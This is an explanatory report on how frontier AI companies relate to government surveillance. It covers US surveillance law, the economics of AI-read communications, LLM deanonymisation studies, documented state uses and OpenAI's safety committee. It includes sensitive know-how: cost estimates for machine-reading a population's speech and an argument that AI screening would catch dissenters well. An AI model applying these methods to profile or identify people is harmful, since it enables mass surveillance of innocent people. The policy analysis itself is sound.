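# AI companies and government surveillance: safety committees, intelligence hires and access to user data

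## Why do people link AI companies to government surveillance?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of them sell models to government agencies, including the US Department of Defense, and their chatbots also store what people type about their health, money, politics and legal troubles. People have argued for some years about what this means for privacy, and the debate became much more intense in early 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI signed a deal of its own.

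People link AI companies to government surveillance because they fear mass surveillance, the collection or analysis of information about large numbers of people who are not individually suspected of anything. Experts have long warned that advanced AI can automatically assemble scattered and individually harmless facts about anyone, such as their location, finances and search history, into a full picture of that person's life (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

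### Three routes

Critics who say that AI companies strengthen state surveillance may have different concerns. Some mean that an agency uses a model to analyse data about people. The agency may have intercepted this data, bought it or held it for years, in which case the AI company supplies only the software. Others mean that an agency obtains users' conversations from the company that stores them, usually by legal demand. Still others worry that former intelligence officials who join a lab might make it more willing to sell to their old colleagues or slower to contest a demand for data. One such official is Paul Nakasone, the former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), whom OpenAI appointed to its board in 2024.

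Different people control an AI company's government contracts, its disclosure of user data and its appointment of former intelligence officials, so critics should not treat these as a single issue, as they often do. How a government customer uses a model depends on the contract and on the company's usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with its models). Statutes and courts determine what user data a company must hand over, whether or not it has government customers. Boards and executives decide whom to appoint.

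A lab that turns down military work must still respond to a search warrant for a user's chats. A company's transparency report periodically counts government requests for user data, but readers can't tell from a low count whether an agency is using the company's model to analyze location records from somewhere else. A former NSA director's seat on a company's board is not evidence that the company gave the NSA anything. To show that, a critic would need to identify a decision that would have been different without the director. These links can overlap, since an agency could seize chat logs with a warrant and then analyze them with a model, but proving it would take evidence of both the seizure and the analysis.

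### The NSA and the 2013 disclosures

Much of the suspicion is older than chatbots. The NSA, part of the US Department of Defense, gathers signals intelligence on foreign targets by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. It also helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the agency, gave journalists a large collection of its classified documents.

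One of the first stories was about PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from nine US internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. An NSA slide described collection "directly from the servers" of these companies, but the companies denied giving the agency such access. Official accounts later described a narrower mechanism, in which the government sent a company a "selector", such as an email address, and the company was legally required to return that account's communications. The government did this under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a law that underlies many of Snowden's disclosures, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

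Other documents showed that a secret court order required the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. Almost none of those customers were suspects. Congress ended this kind of bulk collection in 2015. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had also tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, apparently without either company's knowledge.

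These episodes involved telephone and email companies more than a decade ago, so they don't show what the NSA does with chatbot data today. They do show that a company's willingness to cooperate mattered less than one might expect. PRISM relied on legal compulsion, and Yahoo lost when it fought its orders before a secret court in 2008. Tapping the data-centre links required no cooperation, and none of this surveillance depended on a former official sitting on a company's board.

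### What US agencies can obtain

The Stored Communications Act is the main statute governing access to user data in ordinary criminal investigations. Congress passed it in 1986 with email and remote file storage in mind. It separates content (for a chatbot, what a user wrote, uploaded or received) from non-content data such as a name, an email address or payment records, and investigators must meet much stricter requirements to get content. National security investigators have further powers under other laws, and any agency with the budget can also buy data.

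| Tool | Who approves it | What it yields | Is the user told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency, with no judge beforehand | Basic account details: name, address, connection times, means of payment | The government need not tell the user; the company may, unless a court forbids it |
| Court order under the 1986 Act | A judge, on specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Fuller non-content records, such as detailed activity logs | As for a subpoena |
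| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Content, including prompts, uploads and replies | As for a subpoena |
| Emergency disclosure | The company, if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury | Content or account details, as far as the emergency requires | The Act does not require it |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official, with no judge | Account, telephone, credit and financial records, but no content | Usually not, because the FBI normally adds a gag order |
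| Section 702 directive | A secret court approves the programme once a year; agencies choose the targets | Content and other data of foreigners abroad, with whatever others sent them | No, unless the government means to use the material against the person in a legal proceeding |
| Purchase from a data broker | The agency itself | Whatever is on sale, such as location or browsing records | No |

As written, the 1986 Act lets investigators obtain some stored messages without a warrant. But in 2010, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects stored email. Large providers have since generally insisted on a warrant for content. A warrant requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

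Emergency disclosure is the only legal process in the table that leaves the decision to the company. The Act permits the company to hand over data but does not require it to.

The FBI issues national security letters on its own authority, and a company that objects has to go to court. The FBI may use the letters only in counterterrorism and counterintelligence investigations. The Justice Department (2026) reports 29,203 requests for information in 2025. Of these, 7,519 were about 1,962 US persons (citizens, permanent residents and certain US organisations), 14,004 were about 3,819 foreigners, and 7,680 were for subscriber details alone, about 1,690 people. One letter can contain several requests, and the FBI may count the same person twice if two letters spell the name differently. The totals include requests to banks, telephone companies, credit agencies and internet firms, and there is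 no separate figure for AI companies.

### How Section 702 works, and whether it still exists

Intelligence agencies that want to wiretap someone inside the United States, or an American anywhere, ordinarily need an individual order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, known as the FISA court. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 removed the need for an individual order when the target is a foreigner abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the court authorises this surveillance as a programme for up to a year at a time, and the government does not need the court's approval for each person.

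The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence first certify to the court which categories of foreign intelligence they want. The approved categories are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, the drug trade. The two officials also submit rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the collected communications. Once the court approves the certification and rules, analysts pick a foreigner whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and to have or receive intelligence of an approved kind, and select a phone number or email address that person uses. The government then directs a provider to deliver the communications.

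In 2024 Congress widened the class of companies that must comply with Section 702. It now includes any other "service provider who has access to equipment" that transmits or stores communications, or could do so, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change had vastly expanded the law's potential reach. A company that runs a chatbot on servers it controls seems to fit the definition easily, and an email address on an agency's list may also be someone's chatbot login. It is not publicly known whether agencies have used Section 702 to obtain chatbot data. Companies may report secret national security demands only in broad ranges, so the counts they publish are imprecise.

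Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 without being renewed. Renewal stalled that month as Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The law still operates because Congress had provided that orders and directives already in force would run until their own expiry. Lawmakers and congressional aides say the FISA court gave a one-year approval in March 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027.

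Providers must still comply with existing directives after the repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court keeps its authority over those directives and can hold a company that disobeys in contempt, while companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. In 2008, the same court held that directives issued under an earlier, expired statute remained enforceable.

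If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual order for each target once the current approval runs out. That would drastically change the scale of targeting. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists 606 people targeted under individual FISA orders in 2025, 49 of them US persons. The estimate for Section 702 was 349,823 targets, up about a fifth from 291,824 the year before.

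*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to renew Section 702 by attaching it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants it renewed by then, because he expects the next Congress to pass a very different law. The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations oppose using the defence bill (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, Demand Progress, 2026) and hope a later vote will bring a warrant requirement. On 4 December 2026, Section 702 was still lapsed, but collection continued.

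### Why "lawful" and "not mass surveillance" are different claims

The word "lawful" is increasingly important in government contracts for AI. An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the company. Such a clause rules out only the surveillance that the law forbids, though officials and companies sometimes offer it as reassurance. US law permits a good deal of surveillance in two areas.

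One reason is incidental collection. If an engineer in Ohio writes regularly to a supplier in Istanbul who is a Section 702 target, her messages go into the database along with the supplier's. No judge has considered her case, and nobody needs to suspect her of anything. An FBI agent may later search the database for her name without a warrant, provided the search is reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. Since 2024, the FBI has mostly been unable to search the database solely for evidence of ordinary crime.

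Such searches have become much rarer since 2022. The government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* lists 119,383 FBI searches about US persons in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used or approved another 7,724 US-person search terms for content in 2025. These figures count distinct terms, so one term may represent many searches, and one person may account for several terms. Goitein objects that the FBI has failed to record all its searches and that the true figure may be much higher. But ODNI notes that the FBI receives data on only about 3 per cent of Section 702 targets. None of these figures measures how many Americans' messages the agencies hold.

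Defenders deny that any of this is mass surveillance. Agencies choose every target individually, and ODNI stresses that the law forbids bulk collection. Himes argues in a fact sheet that agencies collect an American's information only when one of some 350,000 foreign targets is communicating with or about that American. Defenders and critics also disagree about whether agencies need a warrant to search the data after collecting it. *Section 702*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The FISA court has taken this side four times. A federal trial court in Brooklyn disagreed in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, in a decision made public in January 2025, and treated the search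 as an intrusion that needs its own justification.

The tax comparison seems weak, since people send the government their tax returns but not their private messages. Still, the defenders have a point about the label, because Section 702 starts with chosen individuals, unlike the old telephone-records programme. But it also lawfully gathers the communications of many people no one chose, including Americans.

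The government has maintained for years that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally, as the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed out in its criticism of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. If that collection counts as incidental, a promise in an AI contract not to surveil Americans "intentionally" may not restrict it at all. Executive Order 12333, which governs much intelligence collection outside the United States, raises the same problem because that collection can also sweep in Americans' data.

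Purchased data is a clearer case. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a mobile phone company. The Stored Communications Act bars phone and online service companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. Neither rule expressly covers brokers, who gather location and browsing records from apps and advertisers and sell them to anyone who pays. Government lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* does not apply to data sold on the open market. An agency can therefore buy from a broker much the same location history that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company.

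A file bought this way covers everyone whose phone ran the app, not a chosen target, and an analyst or an AI model can look for patterns in all of it. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan that an agency which buys huge amounts of data and has AI analyse it may in effect be conducting mass surveillance of Americans, and that this is "not currently restricted by law or prohibited by law". His "may" looks cautious, because bulk purchase followed by automated analysis of everyone in the file is mass surveillance by the definition at the start of this section. A customer who had promised to do only what is lawful could do it without breaking the promise. Jain added that the defence policies OpenAI's contract refers to could change later.

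Other countries regulate surveillance differently. In the United Kingdom, a minister and an independent judicial commissioner must both approve the most intrusive warrants, including those for bulk interception. In the European Union, each member state regulates its own intelligence services, within limits that European courts have set on indiscriminate data retention. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and there is no independent court to approve these demands.

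## What can advanced AI add to state surveillance?

Governments already collect more than their staff can read. An ordinary office worker may send and receive thousands of messages a year, and US agencies have hundreds of thousands of targets under Section 702 alone. Agencies leave much of this material unread, which has protected people who would otherwise interest an analyst. The central argument about AI and surveillance is that language models remove this staffing limit, because a state can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for.

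### Reading as the bottleneck

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at Harvard, made the best-known version of the argument. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), he asked why governments would hold back from AI spying when nobody had limited earlier surveillance. He set out the reasoning again for a law journal in *AI and Spying* (2026).

He separates surveillance from spying. A private detective who puts a woman under surveillance reports where she went, whom she met and what she bought. A detective who spies on her plants a bug and reports what she said. Phones, payment cards and websites made surveillance nearly free, since they log people's movements and purchases anyway. Spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. (Mass surveillance, as most people use the term, covers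 both.)

Language models can do much of the listening in state surveillance. They summarise long conversations well and can sort millions of them by topic. Schneier adds that agencies could search stored conversations without a suspect in mind. An analyst might ask who has discussed a given subject in the past month, who gives instructions that other people pass on, or who is planning to attend a protest.

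With advanced AI, intelligence agencies can analyse the content of messages before selecting which ones a human should read. They have long made that selection using keywords and call records, so the shortage of human readers was arguably less of a barrier than it sounds. But Schneier argues that filters based on particular words are coarse and easy to evade, which seems right. A filter set to "bomb" picks up film reviews and misses two people who have agreed to say "cake" instead. A model also processes the rest of the conversation, and may detect that "cake" is being used in an unusual way.

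Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the same worry in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026. The essay is mostly about AI more powerful than today's. He thinks such AI could break into almost any computer, read all the world's electronic communications, and produce a complete list of people who disagree with their government, including people who never said so openly.

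Amodei describes a second bottleneck, which Schneier's essay leaves out. Repressive governments need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Democracies' safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on the public also depend partly on how many officials would have to cooperate. AI tools need very few operators, so a small group could get around those safeguards. Amodei therefore worries about democracies as well as China, though he considers the Chinese Communist Party the greater danger. He calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines" that no democracy should cross, but he supports most other uses of AI in national defence.

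Amodei disagrees with people who think Americans need no new protection because the Fourth Amendment already forbids domestic mass surveillance. He argues that the government could probably record every conversation held in public, such as on street corners, without violating the Constitution. Nobody worried much about this when nobody could have listened to the recordings, but with AI the government could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment.

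He may be too pessimistic about the courts. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court reasoned partly that a cheap and complete record of someone's movements reveals far more than an officer could learn by tailing a car. In 2021 a federal appeals court relied on that decision to rule against Baltimore's police, who had been filming the whole city from the air. A judge could reason the same way about microphones. But the judges in the Baltimore case were divided, and *Carpenter* has not stopped agencies from buying similar data, so a state would still have room to test the limits.

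Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Both complaints are about Amodei's motives and consistency, and neither gives a reason to think that reading people's communications will remain expensive.

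### What a day's speech would cost to read

Suppose a state records one hour of speech a day from each of a million people. At roughly 150 words a minute, each person's hour contains about 9,000 words. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so the transcripts would come to about 12,000 tokens per person, or 12 billion tokens a day. An analyst who listens for eight hours a day can cover eight people, so the same job would take 125,000 analysts working every day. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for all its work, not just listening.

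The table below assumes that the model writes a 200-token note about each person every day. It uses list prices from late 2025 for a small model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a large one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The analysts' pay is a guess at what a rich country would have to offer.

| Who reads | Assumed price | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | $0.10 per million tokens read, $0.40 per million written | About $1,300 |
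| Large model | $5 per million tokens read, $25 per million written | $65,000 |
| 125,000 analysts | $30 an hour each | $30 million |

Analysts can listen to recordings, but a model that works on text needs transcripts, which may well cost more than running the model. OpenAI charged 0.6 cents a minute when it put its Whisper speech-recognition model on sale in 2023. At that price, transcribing a million hours of audio a day would cost $360,000 a day. A state could spend much less by running free software on its own computers, and emails and chats need no transcription. Even at OpenAI's price, transcription and the large model together would cost about a seventieth as much as the analysts.

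Using the small model to read the messages of all 340 million or so Americans would cost about $435,000 a day. The same work would take 42.5 million analysts, roughly a quarter of the country's labour force. No government could hire that many people, but many government departments could afford the model.

The example leaves out the cost of obtaining the recordings, which for speech would be enormous if people didn't already carry microphones in their phones. A state would still have to break into those phones or compel someone to help. The example also doesn't account for the quality of the notes. Their low cost applies whether or not they are accurate, and the small model might misread sarcasm or confuse two speakers.

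### What models can work out from text

A state with access to everything people write may be able to use AI to infer facts they never stated. Most current research on this began with a 2023 study by Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. They gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal traits, including age, sex, income and location. The first guess of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched the human labellers' answer about 85 per cent of the time, at around a hundredth of the cost. When one commenter complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", the model placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual manoeuvre.

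The labellers inferred the traits themselves, so the 85 per cent measures how closely the model agreed with careful human readers, who may also have been wrong. That comparison is the relevant one for the bottleneck argument, which is about whether a model can do work that a detective could already do, such as noticing the hook turn.

Later work found similar results with newer systems. AutoProfiler, a 2025 system of several cooperating model agents, correctly inferred 85 to 92 per cent of traits from pseudonymous accounts. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that software which strips the names of people and cities from a text is not very effective at preventing such inferences from indirect clues, such as a landmark that exists in only one city.

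Knowing that a writer is a nurse of about forty in Melbourne doesn't by itself reveal her name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could get from such details to a person's identity. Because they couldn't check a guess about a truly anonymous person without exposing that person, they mostly used people who had linked their accounts to their real names, and had a model remove the names and links. In other tests they split one person's posting history in two and checked whether a model could match the halves. The models could decline to guess, and the table shows how often they guessed correctly and how often their guesses were wrong.

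| Task | People to identify | Correctly identified | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the owner of a Hacker News account by searching the web | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25, or 10% of guesses |
| Name scientists from redacted interviews about their use of AI | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2, or 18% of guesses |
| Match a LinkedIn profile to one of 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 1% of guesses |
| Match Reddit users' comments in one film forum to their comments in others | 9,781 | 2.8% | 1% of guesses |
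| Match Reddit users' older comments to ones written at least a year later | 5,000 | About a third | 1% of guesses |

Before language models, the standard technique compared structured records such as film ratings. An adapted version identified 0.1 per cent of people in the LinkedIn task at the same error rate. The web searches in the first two tasks cost between $1 and $4 a person. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would have recognised the same clues, and that the main change is the cost.

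The results depend heavily on how much people write. In the film task, when one guess in ten was allowed to be wrong, the models found 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts rarely and sticks to one subject is still fairly hard to find. The 67 per cent also overstates the danger to careful people, since users who put a LinkedIn link in their profile were probably not trying to hide. But the models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

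The interviews are the closest thing here to a chatbot log. Anthropic had published 125 transcripts of scientists talking to an AI interviewer, with some identifying details removed. An earlier researcher, Li, had identified 6 of 24 scientists from them. Lermen and colleagues chose the 33 who had discussed their past research, and the agent named 11 of them. Nobody had the true answers, so the researchers judged the matches by hand and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted them. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that deleting names from a conversation with an AI won't reliably hide who had it. An agency holding such conversations could identify people in the same way.

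An AI company would have trouble noticing this use of its models, because the work breaks down into summarising, searching and ranking, which ordinary customers do every day. The researchers doubt that providers could block it.

### What governments are known to do

The evidence that states use language models this way is more limited than the experimental evidence, and much of it comes from parties with a stake in the matter. OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it has banned for misuse, and several of these reports describe people who seem to work for the Chinese state.

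OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted help with promotional material for a social media "probe", a tool that would supposedly scan X, Facebook, Reddit, TikTok and other platforms for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content on behalf of a government client. Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a system to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government has detained in large numbers. Other users tried to find out who funded an X account critical of Beijing and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but received only public information.

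These users asked ChatGPT to write about surveillance systems but did not use it to run one, and OpenAI could not confirm that anybody had built either tool. OpenAI calls its findings a limited snapshot and says they are more consistent with individuals using ChatGPT than with an institution adopting it. Similar requests continued into 2026. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) mentions another group of accounts, probably from China, that wanted help designing social media monitoring systems.

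A case from February 2026 is more substantial. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, who used ChatGPT to edit status reports on campaigns to silence critics of the government at home and abroad. The reports called these campaigns "cyber special operations". According to the user, 300 people worked on them in one province, and other provinces had similar teams. They used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and the user said the models they had tried included the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which they ran on their own machines.

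OpenAI could check some of this. Its investigators found a rare hashtag the user had mentioned and fake obituaries of a living dissident that matched another report. These support the user's account of the harassment and propaganda. They don't confirm the monitoring and profiling, which would leave no public trace, and OpenAI says it could not verify which models the teams used. OpenAI also has an interest in the story, because it presents itself to Washington as a builder of "democratic AI" in competition with China. Still, the account is more believable than a public boast would be, because a police employee editing internal reports had little reason to expect an audience.

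If the teams did run their own models, OpenAI's ban took away little more than a tool for editing text. ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead. A US company's usage policy has little effect on how a foreign police force uses a model it has downloaded.

American uses of AI are better documented because US law requires civilian agencies to publish inventories of them, though the public lists leave out intelligence agencies and national security systems. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports more than 200 active uses at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), nearly 37 per cent more than in July 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the department's deportation agency, had added 25. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS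 use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement is the department's leading use of AI, and one inventory entry is for "Open Source and Social Media Analysis".

Two entries seem to illustrate the bottleneck argument. DHS says *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* addresses the "time-consuming manual effort" of reviewing tips from the public. A language model now summarises each tip before an analyst opens it. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* covers ELITE, a tool from the data analysis company Palantir that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants so that officers can find people more quickly.

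Summarising tips is not in itself mass surveillance, because members of the public chose to send them, although the people they denounce had no say. ELITE is harder to classify. DHS told the public that the tool's outputs are only cleaned-up address data, and therefore exempted it from the stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* describes a tool that draws on data from the health department and other government sources, and lets agents choose which neighbourhoods to raid based on how much data points to them. Both descriptions could be accurate if DHS was describing only the AI component. An inventory is good evidence that a tool exists and of what the agency admits to using it for, but it doesn't show how officers use the results or how often the results are wrong.

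DHS exempted 46 uses in this way, almost as many as the 51 it classified as high-impact. It usually reasoned that the software only supports a decision and is not the main basis for it. The same reasoning would apply to most of what worries Schneier. A model that reads a million conversations and recommends a thousand people for attention also only supports a decision, but nobody with the power to decide ever considers the other 999,000 or so people.

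These documents rarely mention frontier labs. FedScoop names one of their models, OpenAI's GPT-4, which ICE uses to score job applicants' CVs. The tip-processing entry refers to commercially available language models that Palantir supplies, but doesn't name their makers.

Press reports on ICE and social media suggest something closer to mass surveillance. In October 2025, *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (Schwenk, 2025) reported that the agency had bought monitoring software from Zignal Labs that the Pentagon and the Israeli military also use. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an investigation by the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The investigators obtained documents in which ICE plans to watch "all social media activities" in real time and seeks contractors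 to write daily reports on "negative references to ICE". The contractors may also compile profiles of users, including their locations and deleted messages, according to *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026).

ICE says its purpose is to identify threats to its lawful operations, and an agency whose officers receive threats has reason to look for them. But a daily digest of negative references would mostly contain complaints about the agency, which are not grounds for suspicion. A programme that worked as the documents describe would be mass surveillance. The documents show what ICE wanted to buy, but not how well it works. The reports also don't say that a language model would do the reading, although it would be an obvious tool.

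### False alarms

The usual sceptical reply to all this is statistical. Suppose that 1,000 terrorists live among 100 million people, and that a state has a remarkably good detector. It flags 99 per cent of the terrorists and only 1 per cent of everyone else. The results are as follows:

- Correct hits: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- False alarms: 0.01 × 99,999,000 = 999,990

Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a terrorist. The detector is accurate, but there are so many innocent people that even a small error rate means it wrongly flags a million of them. Security experts made this argument against data mining after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It still holds with better language models, because almost any realistic error rate gives a similar result when terrorists are this rare.

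The million false alarms used to make this kind of screening impractical. If each took an investigator an hour to check, the state would need 125,000 analysts for a day. But a model can now do the second check too. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 a person for a web search, and at that price a closer look at everyone on the list would cost between $1 million and $4 million. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 980 terrorists and 10,000 innocent people. A third check would leave 970 terrorists and 100 innocent people, few enough for human investigators to handle.

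The weak point is the word "independently", because repeating a test on the same evidence doesn't remove errors that come from the evidence. If a man jokes about blowing up his office and the first model takes him seriously, a second model reading the same messages may well do so too. The second check would need new evidence, such as the man's location history or his other accounts, so the state would have to intrude further on a million people, nearly all of them innocent, to clear them.

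Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account to find, their method could still identify about 9 per cent of those people, with 90 per cent of its guesses correct. This does not settle the base-rate problem, because the estimate rests on a test of only about 5,000 people who had no match. By the paper's own formula, a single wrong guess among those 5,000 would have cut the share of correct guesses from 90 per cent to about 4 per cent. The method happened to make no such mistake at the confidence setting used for the estimate, but 5,000 people are too few to show that it would make almost none among millions. Cheap second checks clearly help, but nobody has publicly shown that they help enough to find 1,000 people among 100 million.

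The base-rate argument also depends on the state looking for something rare. Suppose it instead wants Amodei's list of people who disagree with it, and 20 million of the 100 million do. The same detector would correctly flag 19.8 million people and wrongly flag 800,000, so 96 per cent of the names on the list would belong there. Mass analysis of conversations could therefore be a very good way to catch dissenters, even though it is a poor way to catch terrorists. People who use the false-alarm argument to reassure the public tend not to mention this.

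Errors may not matter much to a state that wants to frighten people. Schneier notes that people who know they are constantly watched conform and censor themselves, and they can't tell whether the system would judge them correctly. The Chinese user in OpenAI's February report described officers making false accusations to critics' employers and landlords, and putting up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives.

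Democracies can tolerate a good deal of error too. ICE has used Mobile Fortify, a face and fingerprint recognition app, since May 2025. A DHS inventory published in January 2026 showed that ICE had not finished assessing the app's impact or set up a way for people to contest its results. ICE calls those results definitive, but Tech Policy Press cites a raid in which the app misidentified the same woman twice.

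It is harder to show that American agencies want to intimidate anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026), a campaigning piece, warns that AI monitoring of protesters, students and journalists will discourage them from speaking. A letter that Rep. Goldman's office (2026) published in April describes a video in which an ICE officer tells someone that he will add them to a "nice little database" and that they are now considered a "domestic terrorist". Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, watched the video at a congressional hearing in March and denied that the department was creating a database of protesters. The officer's remark doesn't prove that the database exists, but the person he was talking to couldn't know whether it did, and might reasonably have stayed at home the next time.

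Acting on what a model finds still takes people. Using AI to read more material gives a police force a longer list of people to visit but no more officers to send. The Chinese operation reportedly employed hundreds of people alongside its AI, and much of their work had little effect. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. People also had to put up the posters and interrogate a young woman suspected of writing a pro-Taiwan tweet.

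## Can the labs' safety and security committees restrain surveillance?

AI companies can decide, within limits, who may use their models and for what. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee that oversees the safety and security of the company's models, has the clearest power within the company to halt a model's release. The public documents that define its job don't mention vetting government customers or protecting users' chats from the police. The committee could probably restrain some kinds of surveillance if its members wanted to, but there is no public evidence that it has tried.

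### From advisory group to oversight committee

OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, soon after starting to train a new flagship model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor, the chair; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior OpenAI employees were also members. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days.

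The SSC had little independence at this stage, since Altman was helping to judge the safeguards on products he was also responsible for selling. Nakasone, the former NSA head, joined OpenAI's board in June, and OpenAI (2024) said it chose him for his experience in cybersecurity. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board in August.

Altman left the committee in September 2024, when the review ended. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists Kolter as the new chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Executives would brief them on safety evaluations before major releases. Together with the full board, they could delay a launch until the company had addressed their concerns. Fortune (2024) reported that this expanded the committee's powers, which until then had been purely advisory.

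A corporate restructuring then turned these arrangements into commitments to regulators. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and had run its business through a for-profit subsidiary since 2019. In October 2025 it converted the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and then held about 26 per cent of its shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have opposed the change. They agreed not to, subject to about 20 conditions, several of which concern the SSC. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

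In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led OpenAI's research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The Foundation's announcement didn't list the other members. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of the restructuring, found all four earlier members still on the Foundation's board that month, so the committee in December 2026 very probably consists of these five people:

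| Member | Background | Joined | Votes on the company's board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning | August 2024 | No, observer only |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | May 2024 | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | May 2024 | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the NSA | June 2024 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | September 2026 | No, observer only |

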